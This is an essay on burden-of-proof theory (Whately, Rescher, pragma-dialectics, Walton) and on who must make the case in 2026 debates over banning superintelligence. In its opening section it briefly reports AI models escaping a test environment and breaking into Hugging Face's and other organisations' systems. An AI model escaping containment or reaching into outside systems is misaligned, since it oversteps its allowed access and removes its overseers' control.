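# Who Must Make the Case? The Status Quo and the Burden of Proof in Disputes over Advanced AI

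## What the dispute over the status quo is about

The burden of proof is the duty to support a position with reasons, and to give it up if the reasons fall short. A claim or arrangement has a presumption in its favour when it stands until someone gives sufficient reason against it, so whoever argues against a presumption carries the burden of proof. In a criminal court, for example, the accused is presumed innocent until the prosecution has made its case. Outside the courts, no judge assigns the burden, and people who disagree often claim the presumption for the status quo, by which each of them means whatever they treat as already in place and needing no defence.

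The parties to the dispute over advanced AI disagree about what the status quo is. They argue mainly about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses the best human minds across virtually all domains. Nobody has built it yet, though several companies are working towards it. Some people treat that work as the status quo and ask anyone who wants to stop it to say why, while others treat the absence of superintelligence as the status quo and ask the companies to show that building it is safe. Theorists of argument, from Richard Whately in the nineteenth century to Nicholas Rescher, Douglas Walton and the pragma-dialectical school, have proposed rules for deciding who bears the burden of proof.

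### The exchange of September 2026

The disagreement became acute after AI agents broke out of their tests over the summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic, a rival company, then found that its models had got into the infrastructure of three organisations, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

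On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill in the UK Parliament to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, had drafted it. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that they asked him to back the bill and to use the UK's G20 presidency the following year to seek an international agreement.

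Sobel and ControlAI argued hard that superintelligence is dangerous, but they did not set out to defend going without it. Under ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft that may differ in places from the version Sobel presented, individuals who develop superintelligence would face up to life in prison and could not plead in defence that they intended any kind of benefit. A court deciding guilt would therefore not consider what the world forgoes without the technology. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, called ordinary AI vital for defence, science and economic competitiveness and excluded it from the ban.

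Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for less than that over the weekend of 12 and 13 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can catch up. He wanted every leading company to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, and Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right", though neither man endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

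Amodei defended the slowdown at some length. He cited AI's growing role in building its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He also addressed the objection that had persuaded him in 2023, when people first called for a pause, that it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. He wrote that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that today's teach them so much that another year or two would greatly reduce the risk. In defence of development itself, he offered his hopes for medicine and economic growth, and half a sentence arguing that not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Pacing, he added, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He accepted the burden of proof for changing the speed of development but took its direction as given.

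His essay is also relevant to what Sobel's bill would disrupt. Amodei wrote that AI has started to help build the next generation of AI across the industry, including at Anthropic. ControlAI's draft would make it an offence to pursue automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work without a person approving each important stage. To the extent that companies already work this way, the ban would interrupt their current research in addition to forbidding a future machine.

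President Trump refused to slow down. On a visit to Ireland he said that the United States was ahead of China in AI and that "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", Business Today reported. In a call with Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, he dismissed the fears as a "hoax". The Indian Express' *Let AI safety catch up* quotes him as saying that the risks Amodei described "won't happen". Trump took for granted both the race with China and a future without disaster. Some people around him put it differently. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, argued that if the companies' unreleased models are dangerous, the companies should slow down themselves instead of asking the government to step in. Miotti quotes Vice President Vance telling them "if you're building Frankenstein, stop".

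The Chinese side also rejected the call, describing it as a "Cold War playbook", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei had coupled his plan with tighter limits on the chips that China can buy, as The Indian Express noted in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A slowdown could therefore understandably look to Beijing like a way to lock in the American lead.

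None of the bills has become law. The British government does not support Sobel's. Parliament listed its second reading for 13 November, but private members' bills like this one very rarely become law because Parliament has so little time for them (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence in late September, along with a pause on the most advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The Senate and House versions were still in committee in November (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November, and a day later Representative Yassamin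 Ansari, an original sponsor, asked her party to put the pause and the ban at the top of its agenda. The White House still prefers to rely on the companies' promises to police themselves (Tom's Hardware, *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*).

Amodei has since called for more legislation but still opposes a stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people, and a generally slower pace at the frontier. He called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he wrote, it would stop.

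### Proponent, respondent and presumption

A smaller dispute shows how the terms work. Ruth and Omar share a garden with an old oak in it, and Ruth wants to cut the oak down. She is the proponent, the party that puts forward a claim or proposal, and Omar, who doubts it, is the respondent. The presumption favours leaving the oak alone, so Ruth has the burden of proof and Omar need not defend the oak before she makes her case. If her only reason is that she dislikes the shade, he can reply that this is not enough, and the oak stays even though he has said nothing in its favour. If she instead produces a surveyor's report that the roots are breaking up the foundations, she raises a counter-presumption, a second presumption that rebuts the first and moves the burden of proof to the other side. Omar must then find fault with the report or give way.

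A presumption determines the outcome when the arguments don't settle a dispute, but it is not evidence for the thing it protects. This matters a good deal for superintelligence, because the most direct evidence about whether people can control one would come from building it.

If Omar goes beyond doubt and claims that the roots hold up the bank behind the house, he must defend that claim, and the dispute becomes mixed, meaning that both parties hold opposed positions. Most disputes over AI are mixed. Miotti holds that superintelligence threatens every nation whoever builds it, while Amodei holds that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small, and each must give reasons. The neighbours may also disagree about the baseline, the state or course of events against which an option counts as a change, a gain or a loss. If the oak is rotting and will fall by itself in a few years, Ruth's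 plan looks like a loss when Omar compares it with the standing tree, but like hardly any change when he compares it with the fallen one.

### Fact, policy and procedure

People arguing about AI tend to mix three questions that need separate answers. The factual question is whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and the policy question is whether development should stop. The procedural question is who must argue first and who loses if nobody proves anything.

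On the question of fact, answers range from Trump's "won't happen" to that of Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer who supports the Sanders bill and told reporters that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present path. According to Business Today, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from misaligned AI above 10 per cent within the decade, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's systems, puts the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. These are the judgements of well-placed people, and there is no record of similar cases from which to derive an estimate. Part of the spread comes from different expectations about how fast AI will improve by default. The blogger thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, traced much of the quarrel over slowing down to this difference.

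People can agree on the facts about AI risk and still disagree about policy. Amodei lists loss of control among the serious risks and still rejects a stop. Someone else could doubt the predicted catastrophe but want a slowdown because, as Amodei himself says, society needs time to deliberate about how it will use the technology. In practice, people put factual and policy claims in one sentence. Amodei's November case against a pause combines judgements about rival states and benefits with the factual claim that it is possible to build AI safely.

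In December, thezvi objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei never explains why he believes the claim about safety. The objection places the burden of proof on Amodei, so thezvi can make it without showing that building AI safely is impossible. He also repeated a request from another blogger, Scott Alexander, that Amodei say whether he would want a pause if every relevant party joined it. An answer would show whether Amodei thinks a pause is undesirable or merely infeasible.

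Legislation can settle the question of procedure. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a company would have to satisfy a federal regulator and get its approval before deploying an advanced system. Executive Order 14409, which set the Trump administration's policy, rules out mandatory licensing, so a company does not have to win approval before release. ControlAI's draft divides the burden between developers and the minister. If a developer's work has materially improved a model at certain "precursor skills", such as cyberattack or the manipulation of people, the court must presume a substantial risk that the work could lead to superintelligence. Before prescribing precautions for developers, the minister must give Parliament reasons for thinking that they are adequate and restrict no more than the threat requires.

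None of these rules would relieve Sobel of his own burden of proof in the House of Commons. As Stan noted, he brought the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives ordinary MPs a few minutes to argue for their own bills. He must therefore make the case for a bill that would shift part of the burden of proof in court to the developers.

### Three candidates for the default

The parties to the dispute treat three different things as the default. The first is continued development, which Trump relied on, as did Amodei in so far as he asked only for a change of pace. The second is a world without superintelligence, which ControlAI wants the law to protect. The third is the absence of catastrophe, which Trump relied on when he said that the disaster would not happen. The first two are rival starting points for policy. The third is a starting point for the factual question of whether a catastrophe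 will happen, and a person can combine it with either of the others.

Calling something the status quo does not by itself create a presumption in its favour. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) used the phrase for what is going on now, a race among a handful of unregulated companies, and in the same sentence called that race a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. He plainly thought that the race needed a defence.

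Since fact and policy are separate questions, the same party can hold the presumption on one but not the other. The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 7–0 to ban artificial superintelligence, and in November 2026 the mayor, Kerry Thomson, announced that she would veto the ban. Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026) reported both sides' reasons. Dave Rollo, who wrote the ordinance, called the danger an existential risk. Thomson acknowledged risks, although she did not go as far as he did, and she did not ask him to prove that AI is dangerous, so his side could take at least the modest version of its claim as granted on the question of fact.

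On policy, Thomson expected Rollo to make the case. Passing a law, she said, "carries responsibilities beyond stating a principle", and the ordinance left open how the city would identify violations, what authority it had over them and what enforcement would take. She also worried that the city might have to monitor private digital activity. Rollo conceded that the ban was unenforceable for now, and said he had hoped it would prompt other cities to act. Thomson offered to keep working with him towards "clear, enforceable safeguards", which is roughly what he would need to propose next time.

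## How four theories decide who must prove what

Ruth had to make the case against the oak because she wanted to change something. Richard Whately, an Anglican theologian and later Archbishop of Dublin, defended roughly that rule. Three later theories start from different questions. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher asked who made the first assertion and which competing claim is most plausible. The pragma-dialectical school, which Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst began in Amsterdam, asks what the two people arguing already agree on. Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher, asked what kind of dialogue they are having.

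### Whately and the ground already occupied

Whately, in *Elements of Rhetoric*, advised inexperienced writers to work out at the start of any dispute which side has the presumption, and to tell their readers. He called a presumption a "pre-occupation of the ground" and insisted that it has nothing to do with probability. The presumption that a prisoner is innocent only requires the accusers to make their case. It does not mean that the law takes his innocence for granted, since the court would then have to release him at once, or that it assumes most people who come to trial are innocent. Similarly, a man in possession of a house need not prove his title until somebody else makes out a claim to it.

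Whately gave no test for finding the presumption. He wrote that "a moderate portion of common-sense" will show anybody where it lies once they think to ask, and he offered a list of cases. Every existing institution has a presumption in its favour, because a change is not a good in itself and whoever demands one should therefore show cause. The critic must show both that the institution is inconvenient and that a change for the better is possible. Courts should presume a book harmless, and protect its copyright, until somebody proves something against it. There is also a presumption against any paradox, by which Whately meant a claim contrary to prevailing opinion, because it is unreasonable to expect people to drop a belief before they hear a reason to. He did not think worse of a paradox for that, and wrote that a true one matters all the more because people do not generally accept it.

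Because Whately's presumption follows what people have established, it can change sides over time, as in his main example, Christianity. When a Jewish peasant first claimed to be the promised deliverer, the burden of proof lay on him, and nobody had to believe him until he gave them reason to. By Whately's day Christianity was long established, and those who denied its divine origin had to describe a conceivable way human beings could have produced it unaided, though they did not have to prove that it really arose that way.

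The presumption can also differ from person to person. For an Anglican and a Presbyterian, it favours the church each already belongs to, and neither should leave his own without a reason. Within a single programme of reform, it can protect some parts and not others. The Protestant reformers had to justify every change they made to the church, but not what they kept, such as infant baptism. Whately complained that people often consider the reformed doctrines as a whole and overlook this difference.

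Whately compared the side with the presumption to troops who can hold a fortress against any attack but may lose if they march out to fight in the open. He thought the theologian Richard Hooker made that mistake by setting out to prove that the office of bishop went back to the apostles, as if he were introducing it. Hooker could have pointed out that bishops had existed for many ages and asked his opponents when the office was introduced. But Whately also saw a disadvantage in holding the presumption. A man who grows up among Christians may never ask why he should believe. When he finally meets objections, they strike him because they are new, and he tries to answer every one before he has looked at the arguments for Christianity.

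Whately illustrates a counter-presumption with a person who proposes lifting an existing restriction. The restriction's defenders can ask for his reasons, because there is a presumption against every change. Whately wrote that the reformer may fairly reply that another presumption rebuts theirs, since every restriction is in itself an evil and the presumption favours removing it unless somebody shows that it prevents a greater one. The reformer need not point to any particular harm that the restriction does. Being unnecessary is reason enough to abolish it, so its defenders now have to prove that it is necessary.

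The example weakens the presumption for existing institutions more than Whately acknowledged. Many institutions restrict somebody, including the property rights he wanted to protect. An owner's right to a field, for example, keeps everyone else off it. If the counter-presumption applies to all such institutions, the rule for institutions mostly protects those that forbid nothing. The two presumptions conflict only when somebody wants to lift an existing restriction. A person who proposes a new restriction has both against him, since he is asking for a change and for a restriction. He bears the burden of proof, which he can meet by showing that the restriction would prevent a greater evil.

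Whately also did not explain how to weigh one presumption against another. Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, note that he allowed presumptions to differ in strength but left arguers only common sense for deciding which should prevail. They also object that he never says what justifies a presumption. In the 1846 edition, which scholars usually cite, Whately began to address these problems by adding an account of deference, the habit of presuming in favour of the most eminent people in a field. He argued that experts are biased towards whatever makes them look superior to the uninitiated, and that this creates a counter-presumption against them, which is often as strong and sometimes stronger.

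Without a justification, the presumption in favor of existing institutions is easy to reverse. *Strategic Maneuvering with the Burden of Proof* (van Eemeren and Houtlosser, 2001) quotes Gaskins, who wrote in 1992 that a modern Whately would sadly report the opposite rule, because the burden now falls on anyone who dares to suggest that existing institutions are doing their job. Alfred Sidgwick objected in 1884 that nobody has the authority to lay down rules like this except within bodies such as courts.

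### Rescher's two burdens

Rescher took the idea of a burden of proof from the courts. In Roman law, as he described it in *Dialectics* (1977), the burden divided the work between plaintiff and defendant before a neutral tribunal, and it lay with the side that made the allegation. He separated two duties that the phrase tends to blur. The first is the duty to support a thesis, which falls on whoever first asserts it. Walton's *Burden of Proof* (1988) quotes Rescher's description of this burden as "static", because it stays with the party who started throughout the exchange. The second is the duty to reply. Once one side has produced weighty evidence, its argument stands for the time being, and the other side has to answer it. This duty can pass back and forth many times.

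A party who produces enough evidence to make the other side reply has made a prima facie case, as Ruth did with her surveyor's report. By making her claim about the roots, Ruth took on the burden of supporting it, and in Rescher's terms the report moved only the duty to reply. Suppose Omar now finds photographs from forty years ago that show the same cracks at the same width. The duty to reply returns to Ruth. If she has nothing to add and the evidence on the two sides looks even, her claim fails because the burden of supporting it is still hers.

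For Rescher, presumption is a guide to how things stand when nobody has brought evidence to the contrary. *On the Normativity of Presumptions* (2022) quotes his formula that "in the absence of specific counterindications" we may accept how things as a rule stand, and that the burden then lies with whoever disagrees. He held that there is a standing presumption for the usual, normal or customary course of things. This is close to Whately's presumption for what exists, but the two can support different conclusions. An old tree that still stands is an existing state of things, but if it is rotten, the usual course of things is that it falls.

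Several claims often compete to explain the same thing. The cracks in Ruth's wall might come from the roots, a dry summer or bad foundations. Godden and Walton report that Rescher gave the presumption to the most plausible claim, which keeps it until somebody shows that another is more plausible. A claim is more plausible when an authoritative source vouches for it, or when it is simpler or more uniform than its competitors. He later added the claim's analogy with what people have accepted elsewhere, its fit, and its power to explain something once people accept it. He also recognised a presumption in favour of the senses and memory, and extended it to instruments such as telescopes and to reference works. In a formal debate, the parties can instead agree on where the presumption lies.

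Rescher requires a claim to earn the presumption by its credentials, whereas Whately thought even an improbable claim could have it if it was there first. This requirement gives Rescher the justification that Whately lacked, but it also means that his two starting points can favour different parties. Suppose Omar speaks first and says that the oak will still be standing next spring. He has the burden of supporting his claim because he made the first assertion, but the usual course of things for a healthy oak is on his side. In 1988 Rescher distinguished claims that need evidence from claims that are justified directly by a presumption, much as the law treats the accused as innocent until proven guilty. This distinction suggests that he might have let Omar meet his burden simply by pointing to the presumption, so that Ruth would have to show that this oak is unusual.

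Rescher called the usual course of things the "cognitive status quo". Van Eemeren and Houtlosser object that in practice people often disagree about what the status quo is. They also object that his theory deals with knowledge, whereas people argue about policies and moral questions too.

The objection about policy is more serious, at least when people are deciding what to do. An expert or a simple explanation can make it plausible that the roots caused the cracks, but neither shows whether a sound wall is worth more than an old tree.

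### Pragma-dialectics and the question of who goes first

Pragma-dialecticians measure real arguments against a critical discussion, an ideal exchange in which people try to resolve a difference of opinion by testing each other's standpoints. In their 2001 paper, van Eemeren and Houtlosser define the burden of proof as the obligation to defend a standpoint once somebody challenges it. The obligation lasts until the speaker has defended or withdrawn the standpoint. They treat the burden purely as a way of organising the test, without the moral or epistemological weight others attach to it.

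Someone who merely doubts has nothing to defend. If only one party has taken a position, only that party has a burden of proof, and it discharges that burden by answering every relevant critical question. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser therefore reject the view, which they attribute to Rescher and Walton, that a prima facie case shifts the burden of proof. They call what happens instead a "shift of initiative", in which the doubter has to make the next move by asking further questions but still has nothing to prove. They count it as unfair for a doubter to abuse this freedom by passing off an opposing standpoint as mere doubt. A speaker can also cheat, for example by treating a listener's doubt as a claim that the listener must prove.

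In a mixed dispute each party must defend its own position, so the remaining question is who goes first. The logician Charles Hamblin had already described a burden of initiative, the duty to defend one's position first, as separate from the duty to defend it at some point. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser argue that Whately's presumptions cannot settle who has this burden. Both standpoints need a defence, so neither can serve as a presumption; only what the parties agree on or take for granted at the outset can. They considered having the party with the easier defence begin, much as civil law recognizes that it is often harder to prove that something did not happen than that it did. But this principle of fairness works only if both parties agree to apply it.

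A year later van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2002), in *A Pragmatic View of the Burden of Proof*, traced how a dispute arises over who should defend their position first. One party challenges the other to defend a position. The other refuses and, when the challenger asks why, issues a challenge in return. The challenger can then defend his own position first or refuse as well. If he refuses, he must explain why, and he cannot simply return the challenge, because he made the first one. He can instead start a discussion about who should go first. In a criminal trial or a parliamentary debate, fixed procedures settle the order. Elsewhere, van Eemeren and Houtlosser look to the conventions that govern what people do with words, such as informing, promising or accusing.

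They compare two short dialogues. In the first, someone cries out over a purple vase, and the other person agrees that it is a pity. "You dropped it!" says the first speaker. The other denies it, and the first replies, "Make me believe you didn't". In the second dialogue, someone mentions that Jan is leaving for Warsaw tomorrow, at ten in the morning. The listener wonders whether that is so. "Yes, isn't it?" says the first speaker, and the listener answers that as far as he knows the train goes at a different time. (The paper prints his answer in two versions, one with trains every odd hour and one with a train at nine twenty, which makes no difference to the argument.)

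Both are mixed disputes in which the first speaker makes a claim, meets opposition and leaves the opponent to argue first. Under a rule that whoever asserts must prove, both first speakers would be at fault. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser think that the first speaker in the train dialogue acts more or less legitimately and that the vase's owner certainly does not.

Their explanation starts from a presumption that what people say is acceptable. Speakers should not say things that their listeners cannot accept, so a listener may presume that they have not, just as one may presume that a driver approaching a red light will stop. A remark keeps this presumption unless it clashes with the pragmatic status quo, the premises that both people accept, openly or tacitly, and that define their relationship. An accusation clashes with it because the listener would have to revise what he took to be a shared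 view of that relationship. The vase's owner has therefore upset the status quo and must defend the charge before the other person defends the denial.

News about a train normally adds to what the listener knows without contradicting it. In the train dialogue, the listener's opposition disturbs the status quo, so he has to justify it first. Once he has, the presumption for ten o'clock is gone, and the first speaker must defend that time. The first speaker would have lost the presumption from the start if he had made it clear that he expected disagreement. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser, adapting a point from Fred Kauffeld, say that proposals resemble accusations in this respect. A proposal asks the listener to revise an expectation about the future that he thought the speaker shared.

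The pragmatic status quo thus belongs to a particular pair of speakers, and it may have little to do with what is established in society or plausible to an expert. It is also hard to inspect, because, as van Eemeren and Houtlosser concede, an accusation or a proposal may conflict only with what the listener supposed the shared premises to be. If each party sincerely supposes that different premises are shared, each will think the other upset the status quo. They also warn in their 2001 paper that when the prevailing status quo is uncertain, a party to a mixed dispute can easily act as though it only had doubts.

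### Walton and the kind of dialogue

Walton defined the burden of proof as an allocation that sets how strong an argument one side needs to persuade the other. He listed three degrees of burden in law: a preponderance of the evidence, clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond reasonable doubt. He thought a burden makes sense only inside a dialogue in which two sides take turns, follow rules and pursue a goal. In the dialogue, each side also builds up commitments, which are the propositions it has accepted so far. In a persuasion dialogue, each side tries to prove its thesis from the other's commitments.

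The global burden covers a party's whole case, and ideally the parties or the rules of the dialogue settle it at the start. Walton named four things that influence it: the theses the parties must prove, the rules of the dialogue, the initial plausibility of each thesis, and any presumption that the setting requires. If one party asserts a thesis and the other only doubts it, the first party bears the whole burden. If the parties defend opposite theses, they bear equal burdens, though a party whose thesis starts out less plausible may have much more to overcome.

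Walton uses safety as an example of a setting that requires a presumption. A doctor in an emergency should presume that the patient's life is in danger if the situation is unclear and the downsides of acting are acceptable. A man who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded is wise to presume that it is. Neither presumption depends on what usually happens or on what people have established. Even if most guns that people pick up are empty, the presumption is sensible because wrongly presuming that a gun is empty could kill someone.

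A case about a lost dress shows why the global burden matters. A customer sought compensation for a dress she said she had left with a dry cleaner, but she had lost the receipt, and the cleaner's books showed no record of the dress. The judge ruled for the cleaner because the customer had to prove that she had handed it in. If she had argued that she must have delivered the dress because the cleaner could not prove otherwise, she would have committed a fallacy. The judge's reasoning and this argument both draw a conclusion from missing proof, and Walton attributed the difference between them to the burden of proof.

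The rules can also cancel the advantage of holding the popular view. On a Canadian television programme called *The Great Debate*, the audience voted on a motion before and after two speakers debated it, and the side that gained more support won. Walton turned this into a formula. If the plausibility of the proponent's thesis goes from *x* to *y*, and that of the respondent's from *u* to *z*, the proponent wins when *y* − *x* is greater than *z* − *u*. Suppose support for the motion rises from 20 to 35 per cent of the audience, while opposition rises from 60 to 62 per cent as undecided people make up their minds. The proponent wins by 15 points to 2, although most of the audience still disagree. A thesis that loses ground scores zero, and if neither thesis gains, neither party has met its burden.

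The local burden concerns a single step in an exchange. Walton describes a questioner in parliament who asked why the government had imposed such "savage and unacceptable cutbacks". The government replied that it was doing its best to retrain employees and proceed humanely. The questioner had assumed that the cutbacks were savage and unacceptable, and would have had to support this contentious claim if challenged. The government did not challenge it and so appeared to admit it. A local burden can move like this at any turn, while the global burden continues to govern the whole exchange.

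In the 1990s Walton came to treat presumption as a move in a dialogue, between an assertion, which the speaker must support or withdraw, and an assumption, which needs no support. Godden and Walton set out his conditions. The proponent puts forward a proposition that would be useful in the argument and bears the burden, at that point, of showing its practical value. The respondent has an opportunity to reject it. If he does not, both parties are committed to it. Either may withdraw it later, but only by showing that the case is exceptional or that new evidence falsifies the presumption. The respondent must also leave it in place long enough for the proponent to use it.

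Suppose that Ruth, planning the work on her oak, says, "Let's take it that the tree surgeon can come in March." Omar doesn't object, and Ruth goes on to argue that March is the best month because no birds will be nesting. Omar can't now drop the assumption just because he dislikes where the argument is going, but he can if the surgeon phones to say he is ill.

Godden and Walton, one of whom invented the scheme, acknowledge a weakness in it. A proponent who presumes a premise takes on as little burden of proof as if he had merely assumed it, but gains as much as if he had asserted it. He should therefore presume as many premises as he can, and a shrewd respondent should reject them all. It is also unclear whether the respondent needs a reason to reject a presumption when the proponent first offers it. Having to falsify a presumption seems a lot to ask when the proponent introduced it only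 because it was useful. Godden and Walton propose a lighter standard, on which defeating a presumption ends its special protection and leaves the claim to be argued on the evidence, like any other.

Walton's account changes when people have to act. He wrote in 1988 that doing nothing may count as an action, because it could preserve or disrupt the status quo. In that case, nobody can avoid the choice by staying silent. He later treated deliberation, in which a group decides what to do, as a separate type of dialogue.

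### The status quo and the proponent in each theory

The theorists do not always use the terms "status quo" and "proponent", so the table gives the nearest equivalents. Whately wrote of existing institutions and of the person "who proposes an alteration", and Walton gave the status quo no fixed place in persuasion dialogue.

| Theory | What counts as the status quo | Who counts as the proponent | How the burden moves |
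|---|---|---|---|
| Whately | Whatever is established at the time, such as an existing institution, a possession or a prevailing opinion | Whoever wants to alter or dispute it | A counter-presumption passes it to the other side |
| Rescher | The usual course of things, and the most plausible of the rival claims | Whoever first asserts a thesis | The duty to reply moves with the evidence, while the duty to support the thesis stays with its proponent |
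| Pragma-dialectics | The premises that both parties accept, openly or tacitly | Anyone who has taken a standpoint, with the party that upset the shared premises going first | Each party keeps its own burden, and only the initiative moves |
| Walton | No fixed equivalent; the starting plausibility of each thesis and the parties' commitments do similar work | Whoever has a thesis to prove, which in a mixed dispute means both parties | The local burden moves from turn to turn within a global burden set at the outset |

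## The view that continued development is the status quo

Whately put the burden of proof on whoever wants to change an existing institution. People who defend continued AI development usually rely on the same rule without naming him. They argue that because companies already build AI and the law allows it, anyone who wants development to stop is proposing a change and must justify it.

President Trump spoke from this position at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He called AI "almost completely good" and opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", his abbreviation for superintelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *'AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*. Hindustan Times also reports that he opposed "robust regulation", but The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) gives the phrase as "globalist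 regulation". The second wording leaves room for American rules and fits better with an interview earlier that month, in which he said he didn't "mind guardrails" and would work on them with Democrats (Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*).

Jensen Huang of Nvidia wants AI developed "as fast as we can" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*, 2026), but he said in the same interview that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). Most people who hold this view accept some rules but disagree with their opponents about who has to make the case. The administration has wavered on that point. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that a process like the Food and Drug Administration's might be necessary to make sure models are safe before release, according to the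 Civitas Institute. Such a process would put the burden of proof on the companies. Executive Order 14409 instead ruled out mandatory licensing.

### An established practice

The argument from established practice begins with current law. In late 2025 Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, debated a ban on superintelligence with Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In Shapira's transcript, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark complains that a company could release a finished superintelligence without breaking any American law, because no safety standards apply. Ball replies that people should be free to release new technology unless they act with "reckless disregard or gross negligence", and that anyone it harmed could sue. Both men assumed that a ban would need a new law, and Whately would have put the burden of proof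 on whoever proposed one.

Chris Koopman and Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute also point to what happened after an earlier call for a pause. They wrote *The problem with pausing data centers* after Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed, in March 2026, to halt data centre construction. Three years earlier, just over 31,000 people had signed a letter asking companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No pause followed, and Koopman and Frazier write that "Nothing fundamentally broke". They ask "Paused compared to what?" and argue that people discover the faults of AI by building and using it. They also argue that the letter's supporters never proposed the rules that the pause was supposed to allow time for.

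Their record covers only the systems that companies have built so far, and part of it is already out of date. They wrote that the troubles to date came from familiar human failures, not from "systems escaping human control". The attack on Hugging Face came a few months later. It fell far short of the catastrophe that some signatories feared, so most of the record stands, but nobody can now use the record to show that AI systems stay where their developers put them.

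Koopman and Frazier also describe people who want a pause as wanting to "preserve the status quo". Taken literally, this would give the presumption to the pause's supporters, since a pause preserves the present stock of models and data centres better than further building does. Koopman and Frazier can still claim the presumption for developing AI as an activity, but a long-standing activity can produce something new.

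Suppose Omar has kept bees in the garden for ten years. If Ruth wants them gone, she has to say why. Now suppose he plans to bring in a strain that nobody has kept before and that some breeders think could kill a person. Omar will say that he is keeping bees, as he always has, and Ruth will say that he is introducing something new. Whately's treatment of the Protestant reformers supports Ruth's view, since their church was old but they still had to defend their changes.

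Some defenders of AI reply that superintelligence is already here. "Americans invented—we just invented SI," Trump said in Shenzhen. He had told the United Nations in September that people should stop calling it artificial intelligence because "artificial" makes it sound fake. Huang's claim is narrower. 龙 (2026), in *黄仁勋发声*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports him saying that a self-driving car with a tenth of the human accident rate is superintelligent within its own field, and that protein synthesis has reached the same point. Neither claim does much to answer the Future of Life Institute's statement calling for a prohibition, which concerns AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* quotes it. A car that drives well does not meet that definition.

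Ball's better reply is that nobody can say where the established series of models ends and the new thing begins. In practice, he argued, a ban would fall on "GPT N plus two". With GPT-5 as the current model, the law would allow GPT-6 and forbid GPT-7 because somebody had decided it was too scary. He expected that by about 2030 a system would have largely solved mathematics and greatly sped up science without posing the dangers Tegmark feared, and he worried that a plausible legal definition would ban it. He also argued that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it in a constrained setting.

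Anyone who drafts a ban has to answer Ball's objection about definitions. Tegmark answered it by leaving superintelligence undefined and requiring companies to show that any powerful system meets safety standards. But the lack of a clear line is also a problem for the developers' argument, because if each model differs only slightly from the last, a company can claim the presumption in favor of development at every step and end up building a machine that nobody ever had to justify. Ball's point about research supports controlled experiments more than a general freedom to build.

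The argument from established practice therefore supports keeping the models that people already use and letting companies continue their present work on them. The Sanders and Casar bill's pause on the most advanced AI would interrupt present work, so its sponsors have to overcome a presumption in favour of that work. The bill's ban on superintelligence would forbid something that nobody has built. The sponsors must still persuade Congress to pass the ban, but companies can't oppose it by appealing to established practice.

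Even the existing practice changes faster than anything Whately had in mind, such as bishops and infant baptism, which had lasted for many ages when he wrote. Koopman and Frazier list GPT-4, GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5, all released within three years, as evidence of progress that a pause would have prevented. It is hard to see how any of these stages could have been an institution when each gave way to the next before most people had got used to it.

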